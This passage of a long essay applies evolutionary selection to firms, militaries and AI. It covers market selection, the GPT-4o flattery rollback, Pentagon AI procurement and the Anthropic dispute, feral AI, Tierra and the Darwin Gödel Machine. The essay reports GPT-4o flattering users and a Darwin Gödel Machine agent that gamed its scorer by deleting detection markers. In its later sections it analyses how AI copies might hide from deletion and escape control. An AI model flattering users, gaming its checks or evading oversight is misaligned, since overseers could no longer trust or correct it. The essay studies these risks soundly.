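Alchian said that firms imitate one another but was rather vague about what they copy. Nelson and Winter (1982), in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, answered that firms inherit routines. A routine is a settled way of doing something, such as how a bank decides on loans or how a factory schedules repairs. Routines consist largely of the habits of people who work together, so they can outlast any one employee.

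In their simulations, a firm that makes an acceptable profit keeps its routines and expands. A firm whose profit is too low looks for better ones, either by changing its own methods or by copying a rival's. An industry's methods therefore change as successful firms grow and struggling firms learn. *Evolutionary Theorizing in Economics* (Nelson and Winter, 2002) likewise attributes firms' skills and routines to both learning and selection.

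In this theory, a firm can spread its routines just by growing, without producing new firms, whereas an animal can't spread its genes by getting bigger. This fits the AI industry, where a few companies grow very fast and seldom split.

AI companies have routines for filtering data, scoring a model's answers and deciding how long to test it before release. Suppose one company tests for two weeks and another for three months, and the quicker company takes customers from the slower one. Models tested for two weeks then have a larger share of the market, even if neither company changes its routines, and a third company may decide to copy the shorter testing.

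### Do firms copy well enough?

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks companies pass on their traits far too inaccurately for selection to build up improvements. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), he grants that incompetent companies go bust, but some stars burn out early too, and losing them does nothing to make future stars last longer. Selection produces complicated adaptations only when survivors pass on what made them survive, accurately and over a great many generations.

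In his example, a gene with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread, and DNA is copied accurately enough for the gene to last that long. Companies only occasionally produce spin-offs, and a spin-off may not closely resemble its parent, since so much of a company's character depends on the people in charge. Even if companies had copied themselves perfectly, there would have been time for ten generations at most.

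If, for illustration, half of all companies fail in each generation, surviving one generation supplies one bit of information, like the answer to a yes-or-no question. Ten generations supply ten bits, enough to pick out one design from 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Yudkowsky says the complex features of companies take hundreds of bits to specify, so nearly all of that information must have come from people thinking.

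Commenters on the post said that companies can pass things on without having offspring, because they acquire one another's staff, methods, documents and software, much of it digital. One cited Eric Beinhocker's book *The Origin of Wealth*, which treats business plans, rather than companies, as what markets select. These replies partly answer the objection about heredity, though another commenter noted that such copying can be slow. Few American companies had adopted statistical quality control even after half a century of efforts to promote it.

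The best reply is that a simple change can be important, even if Yudkowsky's arithmetic is right. The reply uses the example of imaginary tiny machines that copy themselves, each with a circuit to stop the copying. One inherited fault in that circuit would be enough to cause a disaster. Similarly, a company can shorten its safety tests or give its AI agents a weaker rule about obeying the law without a long process of evolution. Ten bits of selection are far too few to design an aircraft, but more than enough to determine whether a product keeps a particular safeguard.

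His objection is also weaker for AI models than for companies, because computers copy models exactly and the popular ones on Hugging Face have many descendants.

### How much of progress is selection?

Economists can measure how much of an industry's progress comes from some businesses displacing others and how much comes from businesses improving themselves. In a well-known 2001 study, Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan followed individual American manufacturing plants from 1977 to 1987 and divided the growth in manufacturing productivity between these two sources. Productivity is roughly how much a plant produces from given amounts of labour, machinery and materials.

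| What happened | Share of productivity growth |
|---|---|
| Surviving plants became more productive | 48% |
| Business shifted towards plants that were already productive | −8% |
| Plants gained business while also improving | 34% |
| New plants were more productive than those that closed | 26% |

The top line corresponds to the transmission term of the Price equation and the rest mostly to selection. The negative figure means that plants that began the decade ahead of the average tended to lose a little business, which isn't what one would expect from Friedman's argument. A different calculation, which averages each plant's size over the decade, gives 65% to improvement within plants, 10% to shifts of business between them and 25% to openings and closures. So about half to two-thirds of the progress came from surviving plants changing what they did.

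Industries differ a good deal. The same three economists found that nearly all the growth in labour productivity in American retailing in the 1990s came from new shops replacing less productive old ones.

In more recent work, Daniel Garcia-Macia, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow (2019) examined American nonfarm businesses from 1983 to 2013 and concluded that most growth came from existing firms, largely through improvements to their own products. Ryan Decker and colleagues reported in 2020 that the growth of American businesses had come to depend less on their productivity. Market selection in the United States is real, but it appears to have weakened, and it works alongside a great deal of deliberate improvement.

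All these studies measure productivity, which isn't the same as benefit to the public. A factory that dumps its waste into a river for free looks more productive than one that pays to treat it.

### The rules decide the winner

Whether the market favours the dirtier factory depends on who pays for the damage. Suppose a careless product and a careful one start with equal sales, and the careless one grows 10% faster in each period because it is cheaper to make. If *r* is the careless product's growth relative to its rival's, its share of sales after *t* periods is

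share = *r*ᵗ / (*r*ᵗ + 1).

With *r* at 1.10, *r*ᵗ reaches 6.73 after 20 periods, and the careless product has 87% of sales. Now suppose the courts make sellers pay for the harm they cause, and the careless product grows 5% slower than its rival. With *r* at 0.95, *r*ᵗ falls to 0.36 over the same time, and the careless product has only 26% of sales. Only the rule about who pays differs between the two cases. The mechanism is the same in both, and it also spread adult milk digestion among dairy farmers.

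The timing of liability also matters. If the harm is discovered only after ten periods, the careless product will have 72% of sales by then. If liability applies from that point on, the product still has 61% after 20 periods and doesn't fall below half until the 29th. In practice, the careful seller might have gone bankrupt long before then.

The example leaves out copying between sellers. The careful seller may become careless to keep up if there is no liability, and the careless seller may become careful if there is. Because so much change in real industries happens inside firms, either outcome could come sooner than in the example.

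### Selection by buyers' approval

AI companies can learn what users like much faster than courts can determine what harms users. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, praised feeble ideas, confirmed users' doubts and encouraged their anger. Examples soon spread online, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

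OpenAI then published an account of what had gone wrong. It had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and it believed that the update's changes had together weakened another signal that limited flattery. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it before full release seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its manner felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update.

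Users' approval favoured flattery twice, first among the model's possible answers during training, then when OpenAI compared the new version with the old one. This is a clear case of unconscious selection. OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the new version supports Boudry and Friederich's view that AI is domesticated, because the company could put the old version back.

But the correction came from public complaints and a company decision, and there is little sign that lost sales forced it. People complained because the flattery was crude. A version that flattered somewhat less might have kept its good ratings and stayed in use. Users also don't always want the correction. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people missed the older model's warmth that the company brought it back for paying customers within days.

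Approval is an even poorer guide when the buyer isn't the person affected. An employer who buys software to screen job applicants will keep the program that saves money, and the applicants it wrongly rejects have no say in the choice.

Hendrycks describes how competition could weaken human oversight in a similar way. At first, people check an AI system's work carefully. After months in which they find nothing to correct, the checking looks like a waste of money, and a company that keeps paying for it has higher costs than one that doesn't. But when dangerous failures are rare, months of clean results are only weak evidence that the checks are useless.

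### Aviation and nuclear power

Boudry and Friederich respond to such fears by pointing to two dangerous industries that became safer while companies competed. Airlines investigate accidents thoroughly and advertise their safety records because passengers care about safety. An airline that neglects safety can lose a lot of money. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious failures in Pan Am's security, and the legal settlements contributed to the company's bankruptcy.

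The calculated risk of damage to a reactor's core has fallen over the decades, although early critics of nuclear power expected a race to build cheap reactors to erode safety standards. Nuclear power now causes very few deaths per unit of energy, even counting accidents and waste, and some analysts think the safety rules have become excessive.

Airlines and nuclear power both show that competition needn't erode safety, as Hendrycks accepts, but for different reasons. An airline passenger is both the buyer and a possible victim, and nobody can hide a crash. A household that buys electricity usually can't tell which reactor generated it, so customers can't have done much to make reactors safer, and most of the credit must go to regulators and engineers. Nuclear power is good evidence that rules can work in a competitive industry, but it gives little reason to think buyers will reward safety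 by themselves.

Market pressure sometimes fails even in aviation. Boeing updated its 737 under strong competition from a new Airbus. Two crashes of the resulting 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Governments grounded the aircraft for well over a year, but airlines had few alternatives and went on to order many more.

Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than nuclear reactors or aircraft. A reactor can fail in a limited number of well-understood ways, such as losing its coolant, and regulators can work through them one at a time. AI has a far wider range of uses. It could help someone make a biological weapon or let a small group seize power. A rogue system could take control of computers and energy supplies, and there are probably dangers that nobody has listed yet. AI systems are also opaque to the engineers who build them, unlike reactors and aircraft.

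They don't think either difference would favour selfish machines. Because AI has so many uses, they expect developers and regulators to test it in many ways, and people with some foresight to choose each test. This is a reasonable answer on selfishness. But running many tests protects people only if one of them covers the fault in question, and OpenAI ran many tests on GPT-4o without measuring flattery.

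### When companies no longer need workers

Liability, complaints and consumer choice all work because companies need people's money or cooperation. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues consider what would happen if that need faded.

1. Economies serve people partly because they depend on them. Firms have to pay workers, and workers spend their wages on things they want.
2. AI becomes cheaper and better than people at most kinds of work, and firms that refuse to switch lose out to firms that do.
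3. Wages shrink as a share of income, so a growing part of production goes to whoever still has money to spend, including companies that mainly buy from one another.
4. Governments that can tax AI-run companies depend less on citizens' work and taxes, and so have less reason to protect them.

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose control over their future without any AI system rebelling or seizing power. Their argument depends on competition, but not on selfish machines. It doesn't even depend on natural selection in Lewontin's sense, since a firm that replaces its staff is changing itself rather than leaving descendants. Penrose traced competition to people's wish to make money, but a company run by AI under standing orders to maximise profit could have the same motive with hardly any people involved.

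The fate of working horses partly illustrates what Kulveit and colleagues fear. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the 1910s but only about 3 million by 1960, after cars and tractors replaced them. Nobody set out to get rid of them. But the comparison is limited because horses had neither property nor the vote, the two things most likely to protect people.

Pensioners are a more hopeful comparison. They do no paid work, but shops and travel companies compete for their business because they have savings and pensions. Markets respond to spending wherever the money comes from, and people without jobs could live on income from shares in AI companies or on payments funded by taxing those companies. People who lost their wages would therefore lose influence only if they also failed to secure some other income.

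The premise about governments matters because today's pensioners rely on states that need workers' taxes and cooperation, and those states might honour their promises less reliably if they needed neither. Countries that depend on oil provide some evidence for this, since many of their governments collect little tax from ordinary people and give them little attention. Norway, however, was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one while saving much of the revenue in a public fund. Its example suggests that people would be wise to secure a claim on the income from AI while companies and governments still need their work.

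## Does military rivalry select technologies as nature selects organisms?

A government might want to introduce AI slowly, so that its citizens have time to secure a share of the income. But it also has to think about other countries' armies. Courts can make a careless seller pay for the harm he does, but they can't reliably disarm a state that breaks its promises.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe built a theory on this problem in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Technological determinism is the view that technology follows its own course and shapes society, whatever people would prefer. Scholars mostly use the term to dismiss one another's claims, but Dafoe defended a mild version of the view.

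1. Some technologies make a state richer or stronger in war.
2. A state can decline such a technology, but it then loses power to states that adopt it.
3. In time it copies them, or they come to dominate it.
4. The technology therefore spreads, even if most governments would have preferred a world without it.

Dafoe calls the idea that military rivalry selects technologies "military-economic adaptationism." Butler's "Book of the Machines" contains much the same argument, but Dafoe is more careful about where it applies. The most important condition is scale. Officials in one ministry make real choices over five years, but across all the great powers over two centuries, such choices may hardly have affected which technologies spread. Competition also has to be intense, because a state with no serious rival can turn down any technology, and the technology has to give a real advantage.

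A simple game makes the last condition more exact. Let *a* be the advantage that a weapon gives a state over a rival without it, and *c* the cost of having it. Each entry shows the result for the state that chooses the row.

| | Rival declines | Rival adopts |
|---|---|---|
| Decline | 0 | −*a* |
| Adopt | *a* − *c* | −*c* |

If *a* is 5 and *c* is 2, adopting gives a state 3 instead of 0 when the rival declines, and −2 instead of −5 when the rival adopts. Both states therefore adopt and end up with −2, though they would have had 0 if both had declined. This happens whenever *a* is greater than *c*.

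Suppose the two states sign a ban, and a state that breaks it has a chance *q* of getting caught and facing a penalty *p*. Adopting the weapon then benefits a state only if *a* is greater than *c* + *qp*. With a 50% chance of detection and a penalty of 8, *c* + *qp* is 6, and both states do better by keeping the ban. So restraint should be most common where a weapon has little use, or where cheating is easy to detect and punish.

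### Arms races in nature

In 1979 the biologists Dawkins and Krebs, in *Arms races between and within species*, described how an adaptation in one lineage can change the selection pressure on another and lead to a counter-adaptation. If each side keeps responding, the result can be runaway escalation. Cuckoos, for example, lay their eggs in other birds' nests. Hosts that throw out odd-looking eggs raise more of their own young, which favours cuckoos whose eggs look like the host's. Better mimicry then favours hosts that are better at telling the eggs apart.

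Arms races also help to explain why evolution sometimes keeps going in one direction. A change in the climate may favour thicker fur for a while and then reverse. Dawkins and Krebs, quoted in *Evolutionary arms races and life* (Wadhawan, 2013), argue that rivals, which are also part of the environment, are different because they keep adapting.

In a symmetric race, both sides compete at the same thing. Trees in a forest grow tall mainly because their neighbours do, and they could all save a great deal of wood if they all stayed short. This is the game described above, with height as the weapon. Other races are asymmetric, such as those between predators and prey. Dawkins and Krebs proposed the "life-dinner principle" for these races. A rabbit that loses the chase loses its life, while a fox that loses only misses its dinner, so selection for speed is stronger on rabbits.

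Military rivalry closely parallels evolutionary arms races, both between similar competitors and between attackers and defenders. The British and German navies raced to build the same kind of battleship before 1914, and makers of armour have long competed with makers of shells. There is also a rough counterpart to the life-dinner principle, which holds that prey face stronger selection than predators because they risk their lives while predators risk only a meal. In wars such as Vietnam, one side was fighting for its existence as a state, while the other, the United States, could go home, and it lost despite having far better weapons.

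Unlike trees and rabbits, states can agree to stop an arms race, and they can respond to a weapon that a rival has merely announced. An animal population evolves defences only against enemies that its ancestors met. Foresight makes military races faster than natural ones, but it also means a government can race against a threat that doesn't exist.

### How often do states die?

Natural selection is powerful partly because so many organisms die before they reproduce. States die much less often. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, made the first systematic study of how often states die and why. She counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. According to Knowt's study notes on her article, she counted 50 deaths, most of them violent, among the 202 states that existed at some time between 1816 and 2003.

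That is about a quarter. In a later book, *State Death*, Fazal observes that half the countries on a map of 1816 have since disappeared. The two figures are compatible because the total of 202 includes the many countries that became independent after 1945, few of which have died.

The count also depends on what qualifies as a state. *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816-2011* uses broader criteria and finds 363 states, including whole regional systems that older lists left out. It counts 134 states in 1816. The number fell steeply in the mid-nineteenth century, reached its lowest point in 1912, and has risen since 1945. Some of the vanished states had joined larger ones through unification, as Bavaria joined the German Empire.

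Yudkowsky's measure of selection among companies, applied to states, gives about one bit of information over two centuries for the states lost from the map of 1816, and about 0.4 bits for a loss of a quarter of them. Even if conquerors had always destroyed the worst-armed states, that would be far too little information to shape anything as complicated as a modern army.

They also did not always destroy the worst-armed states. Fazal found that the states in most danger were buffer states, which lie between two rivals. Each rival fears that the other will seize the buffer, so it has a reason to seize it first. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland among themselves in the eighteenth century, and better weapons would not have changed Poland's position between them. According to Knowt, Fazal found only a weak link between a state's power and its survival. Lemke (2025), in *How States Die*,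 likewise reports that states which win conflicts do not survive longer. In Godfrey-Smith's terms, this makes states a poor Darwinian population, because their survival depends much more on circumstances than on their own qualities.

After 1945, violent state death nearly stopped. Fazal attributes much of this to a changing attitude to conquest. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a large coalition drove it out within seven months. There are exceptions, such as South Vietnam, and conquest that stops short of ending a state continues, as in Ukraine. But today a government that falls behind in weapons is unlikely to lose its country altogether.

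Dafoe's theory is consistent with this evidence, because it doesn't require states to die, and they can lose territory, trade or influence instead. Deaths may also be rare because governments took the danger seriously and armed in time. A similar objection applies to Lemke's result, since states that win many wars may also be the ones with dangerous neighbours. Still, if elimination is this rare, military technology must spread mostly through fear and imitation.

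### War and the growth of large states

Conquest probably mattered more in the distant past. *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2013) tested this with a simulation of Africa, Europe and Asia between 1500 BC and AD 1500. The simulation divided the map into squares, and each square with farming began as a small independent state. States could acquire institutions that help large numbers of strangers cooperate, such as a bureaucracy. These institutions took resources to maintain and tended to disappear unless something favoured them.

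In the model, states with more such institutions won wars more often, annexed their neighbours and sometimes imposed their institutions on them. Military technology, above all the use of horses, spread outwards from the edge of the Eurasian steppe. Wherever it arrived, war became more intense and conquerors became more likely to impose their institutions on the people they defeated.

Turchin and colleagues then compared where the model produced large states with where historians find them. The model explained 65% of the variation. When they removed the spread of military technology from the model, it explained only 16%.

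This is good evidence that war has worked as a form of selection on societies. Institutions varied, the conquered inherited them from the conquerors, and some spread much further than others. But the model did not apply selection to weapons. They spread from neighbour to neighbour and made possible the wars that selected institutions. The result therefore supports a claim about which kinds of society grow large, but offers little evidence about which weapons win.

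A close fit also doesn't establish the cause, because anything else that spread outwards from the steppe would predict a similar map. *Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe* (Currie, Turchin and colleagues, 2020), a later statistical test, found that how long people had farmed a region also predicted large societies. The simulated process also took three thousand years, while defence ministries now expect to change their software every few months.

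### Choosing weapons in peacetime

Modern governments buy most of their weapons when they are not fighting a serious enemy. Planners therefore have to select weapons by predicting how they would perform, usually from trials, exercises and whatever they know about their rivals.

Military rivalry can spread a design before battle has tested it. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which was faster than earlier battleships and carried many more heavy guns. Other navies promptly began building ships like it, before any such ship had fought another. The main British and German fleets met in only one full-scale battle, at Jutland in 1916, and it was indecisive. By the 1940s aircraft carriers had made battleships secondary.

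Forecasts can also be wrong without anyone noticing. In the 1930s the US Navy developed the Mark 14, a torpedo with a secret magnetic detonator. It was expensive, so the navy rarely tested it with a live warhead. Once war began, submarine crews found that the torpedoes ran too deep, went off early, or hit ships without exploding. The office responsible for the torpedoes tended to blame the crews, and the navy took until late 1943 to correct all the faults. In a market, customers would probably have found the faults sooner because they would have been using the product.

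*Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* (2019) warns that military historians can credit victories to the winner's weapons without meaning to. In 1940 France and its allies had at least as many tanks as Germany, and many of theirs had thicker armour and larger guns. Germany won largely because it concentrated its tanks, gave them radios and attacked where the French did not expect it. An army that copied only German tanks would have missed the main reasons Germany won.

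### Weapons that states gave up

Some weapons bans have lasted for decades, so military rivalry does not force states to adopt every useful weapon. A 1972 treaty prohibits biological weapons, and a 1993 treaty prohibits chemical weapons and provides for inspections. In 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the chemical stockpiles that members of the 1993 treaty had declared.

States have seriously violated both bans. The Soviet Union signed the treaty on biological weapons and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The treaty had no inspectors, so *q* was close to zero. Syria killed hundreds of people with nerve gas near Damascus in 2013. Iraq used gas heavily against Iran in the 1980s, when Iran could not retaliate with gas. Germany and Britain, by contrast, held large stocks of gas during the Second World War and did not use them against each other's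 armies.

Neither kind of weapon in these examples is very useful to a strong army. Soldiers can wear masks, wind can carry gas the wrong way, and an epidemic may infect the side that started it, so *a* in the game above was small. Giving up such weapons was an achievement, but we can't infer much from it about weapons that could decide a war.

Nuclear weapons are a harder test, because they give such a large military advantage. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that between fifteen and twenty-five countries might have them in the 1970s. Only nine are thought to have them now, although many more could have built them, and South Africa dismantled the ones it had made. Alliances protected some countries that might otherwise have wanted a bomb, and inspections and sanctions discouraged others. This restraint counts against any strong version of technological determinism, but it also depends on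 reactors and enrichment plants being hard to hide, which is only partly true of AI. Inspectors could find a large data centre, but they would find it much harder to learn what an army had trained a model to do.

People who think that countries can give up a technology often cite Japan. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin describes how Japanese armies of the late sixteenth century used firearms on a scale that few European armies could match. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, the country largely returned to the sword. Perrin concluded that people can choose to reverse technical progress.

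Other historians dispute this, arguing that guns declined because Japan was at peace, not because anyone renounced them. The shoguns restricted gun-making, but they and the regional lords kept large arsenals, and farmers used guns to scare animals off their crops. Either way, the case fits Dafoe's conditions rather well. The shoguns could let a useful weapon decline for two centuries because they had defeated their rivals at home, and the sea and their own policy of isolation kept foreign armies away. The decline ended after American warships arrived in 1853, when Japanese leaders began importing modern weapons in earnest, and by 1905 Japan had defeated Russia.

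### What the Pentagon wants from AI

In a January 2026 memorandum, the US Department of War (2026), as the defence department now calls itself, set out unusually plainly what it selects AI for. It ordered its staff to make the newest models available to the armed forces within 30 days of public release. Meeting that deadline will be a primary criterion for buying models in future. Contracts must permit "any lawful use", and the department wants models without usage policies that might limit lawful military work. It will decide which systems to fund or drop mainly by measuring how much people use them and how much they help.

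The memorandum describes military AI as a race and says that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It calls its demands "AI fitness standards". The Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* says that carrying out the plan "is not optional".

Dafoe's second premise appears here as an order. But when the secretary signed it, no enemy had beaten the United States with AI, so the pressure came from a prediction. The selection is also thoroughly methodical, in Darwin's sense, and these systems count as domesticated under Boudry and Friederich's test.

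Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, soon refused to accept the policy. The company had long worked with the department but did not allow it to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the department demanded that Anthropic accept all lawful uses. Its chief executive publicly explained the refusal in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that such surveillance was incompatible with democratic values, even where the law had not yet caught up with it. He accepted that autonomous weapons might one day be vital, but said current AI was not reliable enough to control them.

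The government then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk". According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), it also told all federal agencies to stop using the company's products permanently and banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. By September the department had moved about 90% of its classified work to rival companies' models, a senior official told Vincent (*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

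Courts have disagreed about whether this was legal, because the government used two different laws. In August a judge in San Francisco struck down one designation, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic wants the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

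The dispute partly supports the fear that military competition selects against safeguards. Other suppliers replaced the most restrictive one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge pointed out that its replacement would also have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Companies that watched this happen can learn from it without going through it themselves.

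However, the safeguards had not failed any test of performance. Amodei wrote that, as far as Anthropic knew, they had not slowed the armed forces' use of its models. The department based its case on future risks, particularly that an overly constrained model would shut down in the middle of an operation. That is a reasonable worry for an army, and the appeals court took it seriously. Rivalry with other countries explains why the department would want a different supplier, and Amodei had already accepted that it was free to choose one. But rivalry does not so easily explain a ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic.

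Suppliers also have some bargaining power. In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) reports obtaining a contract document in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that the document was a draft, that it rejected the wording and that the Pentagon agreed to remove it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the final contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours.

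An army has good reasons to want a model that carries out lawful orders without fuss, but it also needs one that won't help an officer commit a crime. If models that refuse fewer lawful orders also tend to refuse fewer unlawful ones, a military that selected models for obeying lawful orders would also make them more likely to obey unlawful ones, just as charging for text made Pilgrim and colleagues' agents inaccurate. The department could guard against this by testing models on both kinds of order.

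### Nature, markets and militaries

Militaries select in two quite different ways, depending on whether they are at war, so the table gives them two rows.

| | Who selects | On what criterion | How often | How losers are removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nature | No one | Descendants left | Every generation | They die or leave fewer offspring |
| Markets | Customers, investors, rivals and courts | Expected value for money, and profit | With every purchase | They lose sales, go bankrupt or copy the winner |
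| Militaries in peacetime | Officials and politicians | Predicted performance, cost and trust in the supplier | With every budget or contract | Officials cancel the contract or retire the weapon |
| Militaries at war | The enemy, and commanders who respond | Results in battle | Rarely, but then constantly | They fail in combat and armies replace them; states rarely die |

War is the human case closest to natural selection, because each side unintentionally improves the other's weapons by destroying the bad ones. In Ukraine, both armies have tested drones against each other every day for years, and engineers on each side change their designs within weeks to get around the other's jamming. But even there, people create the variants on purpose and choose which ones to build more of.

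Most military AI will not get such a test. Suppose a ministry replaces its models every three months and fights a serious war every ten years. It would go through forty models between wars, choosing each because it did well in exercises, pleased its users or satisfied a contract. A fault that those checks miss could persist through all forty, as the torpedo's faults lasted through years of peace.

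## Could AI systems come to evolve without human control?

So far, customers, generals and engineers choose AI systems, though often badly. In April 2026 Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that this could soon change. In their abstract, which The Living Library reprints, they describe two ways AI might evolve. In a breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce. In an ecosystem scenario, AI systems compete in an open environment, and those that are best at spreading become common whether or not anybody wants them.

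The distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios is the one Boudry and Friederich had already drawn between domestication and blind selection. They agree that AI systems could gravely endanger human societies if they went feral, meaning that descendants of domesticated systems reproduced without human control. The dispute is about how close AI systems are to going feral and how much damage they would do.

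### What an ecosystem would need

Programmers already breed AI routinely. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes several examples from the PNAS paper. Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt produce many versions of the instructions for a language model, test them and make variants of the best. AutoML-Zero started from basic mathematical operations and rediscovered some central ideas of machine learning. In each case, people wrote the test that determined which variants survived.

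An ecosystem needs the same variation and heredity, but its members must reproduce without a person deciding that they should. Müller and colleagues name two thresholds that AI has not yet crossed. The first is self-maintenance, because people supply AI systems' electricity, hardware and repairs. The second is open-ended evolution, which keeps producing new forms. Companies' rules about where to run AI still limit it.

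AI systems may not need to maintain themselves in order to evolve. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* recalls a meeting at which the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and two founders of AI, Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, argued that computers would evolve to succeed humans. The essay replies that this can't happen unless computers replicate "completely without human intervention". That condition is too strict, because viruses evolve even though they can't copy themselves without a host cell. AI systems could likewise evolve on computers that people maintain for other purposes.

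AI systems wouldn't have to be cleverer than people to evolve without human control. The rabies virus has no intelligence, yet it changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. Müller and colleagues therefore think the ability to evolve is a more important milestone than human-level intelligence. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they also argue that AI and people need some of the same resources, so an efficient self-copying system would eventually take things we can't live without. But a system that stole computing power would be an expensive nuisance long before it threatened anyone's food supply, and people would try to stop it in the meantime.

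They also expect AI to evolve much faster than organisms do. Animals can't pass on what they learn through their genes, but an AI system could pass its improved parameters or memories straight to its copies. It might also work out what code it needed and find it on the internet, much as bacteria pick up resistance genes from other species. Selection would still be blind even if variation were directed in this way. Copies that designed good improvements would outnumber copies that didn't, even if none of them was trying to outcompete the others.

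### What happened in Tierra

The best-known model of a digital ecosystem is Tierra, which the ecologist Tom Ray built around 1990. Ray wrote an 80-instruction program that could copy itself in the memory of a simulated computer. The simulation occasionally changed instructions at random, divided processing time among the programs, and deleted old or faulty ones when the memory filled up. Ray didn't specify what kind of program it should favour.

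Short programs took less time to copy, so they spread. Then a parasite of only 45 instructions appeared, which had lost the instructions for copying and used its neighbours' instead. According to The Brighter Side of News, some hosts evolved resistance, and then hyperparasites evolved that exploited the parasites. Cooperative programs emerged later, and cheats invaded them. In Avida, a later system where programs earned processing time by solving logic problems, parasites repeatedly drove their hosts to evolve more complex functions.

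Tierra shows that exploitation can arise without intelligence and without any human writing to imitate. But Ray supplied a working self-copier at the start and designed the simulated computer so that programs could often still run after random changes, which usually break ordinary software. Nobody was defending the memory against these programs, either. So Tierra is good evidence of how programs behave once they are in an ecosystem, but very little evidence that AI will end up in one. Its programs also remained tiny and eventually produced little that was new.

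### How control can breed resistance

Müller and colleagues argue that if AI systems escaped, trying to delete them would be like treating an infection with antibiotics, which kill the vulnerable bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. They conclude that any imperfect control will select most strongly for the ability to escape it.

The effect can be very fast. If a clean-up program deletes 99% of ordinary copies but only 50% of copies that hide well, and the survivors then multiply until their numbers recover, each round makes the hidden copies 50 times more common relative to ordinary ones. If one copy in a million hides well at first, hidden copies make up about 11% of the population after three rounds and 86% after four.

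But selection can only favour variants that exist, and a shrinking population may die out before a resistant one turns up. Let *R* be the average number of new copies that each copy makes before somebody deletes it. If *R* is below 1, a population of *N* copies makes, on average, this many more before it disappears:

new copies = *NR* / (1 − *R*).

If *R*, the average number of new copies each copy makes, is 0.5, a population of 1,000 will make about 1,000 more copies before it dies out. If one new copy in a million is resistant, the chance that at least one of these will be resistant is about 0.1%. With an *R* of 0.99, the population makes 99,000 more copies and the chance rises to about 9%. Once *R* is above 1, the population grows and a resistant copy will eventually appear.

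Smallpox shows that imperfect control can be enough. It is the only human infectious disease that people have eradicated, and *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Boudry, Quillette, 2026) uses it to show how hard eradication is. Yet vaccination never reached everyone. Enough people were vaccinated to keep the virus from replacing itself, and it disappeared without evolving resistance to the vaccine.

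But the figure of one in a million holds only if changes are random. An AI system that could work out why its copies kept disappearing might write a resistant version on purpose, and then even a small population would be dangerous. Müller and colleagues want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised and complete. Complete control would be safest, but judging by the arithmetic, it would be very important to find the first copies quickly if that control failed.

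### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Müller and colleagues think some AI research is becoming more like an ecosystem, and the most striking case is the Darwin Gödel Machine. It breeds agents, which are programs that let a language model edit files and run commands. Agents with high scores and few offspring are most likely to become parents. Weaker agents can stay in the archive because their descendants are sometimes excellent. Only these programs evolve, and the underlying language model stays the same.

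*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) reports that its agents' success rate rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The improvements included better file-editing tools and the practice of producing several solutions and choosing between them.

Boudry counts the Darwin Gödel Machine as breeding because people chose the problems its agents work on and no agent reproduces outside the experiment. He likes a comparison he credits to the chatbot Claude, in which the Darwin Gödel Machine is like a corn breeder and Tierra is like a dish of bacteria exposed to antibiotics.

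His classification is right, though breeding didn't guarantee good behaviour. In a side experiment, the researchers wanted agents to stop reporting results from tools they had never run. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect these false reports. The researchers noticed and could discard that agent.

Small changes could turn a system like this into something closer to an ecosystem. Suppose each agent had to earn money to rent its own computer, and produced a new version of itself whenever it had saved enough. Its customers would affect how many descendants it had, but nobody would decide which agents reproduced, and theft might pay as well as honest work. For now, the main obstacle is that people run such experiments in sealed environments with their own tests.

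### Many breeders or an ecosystem?

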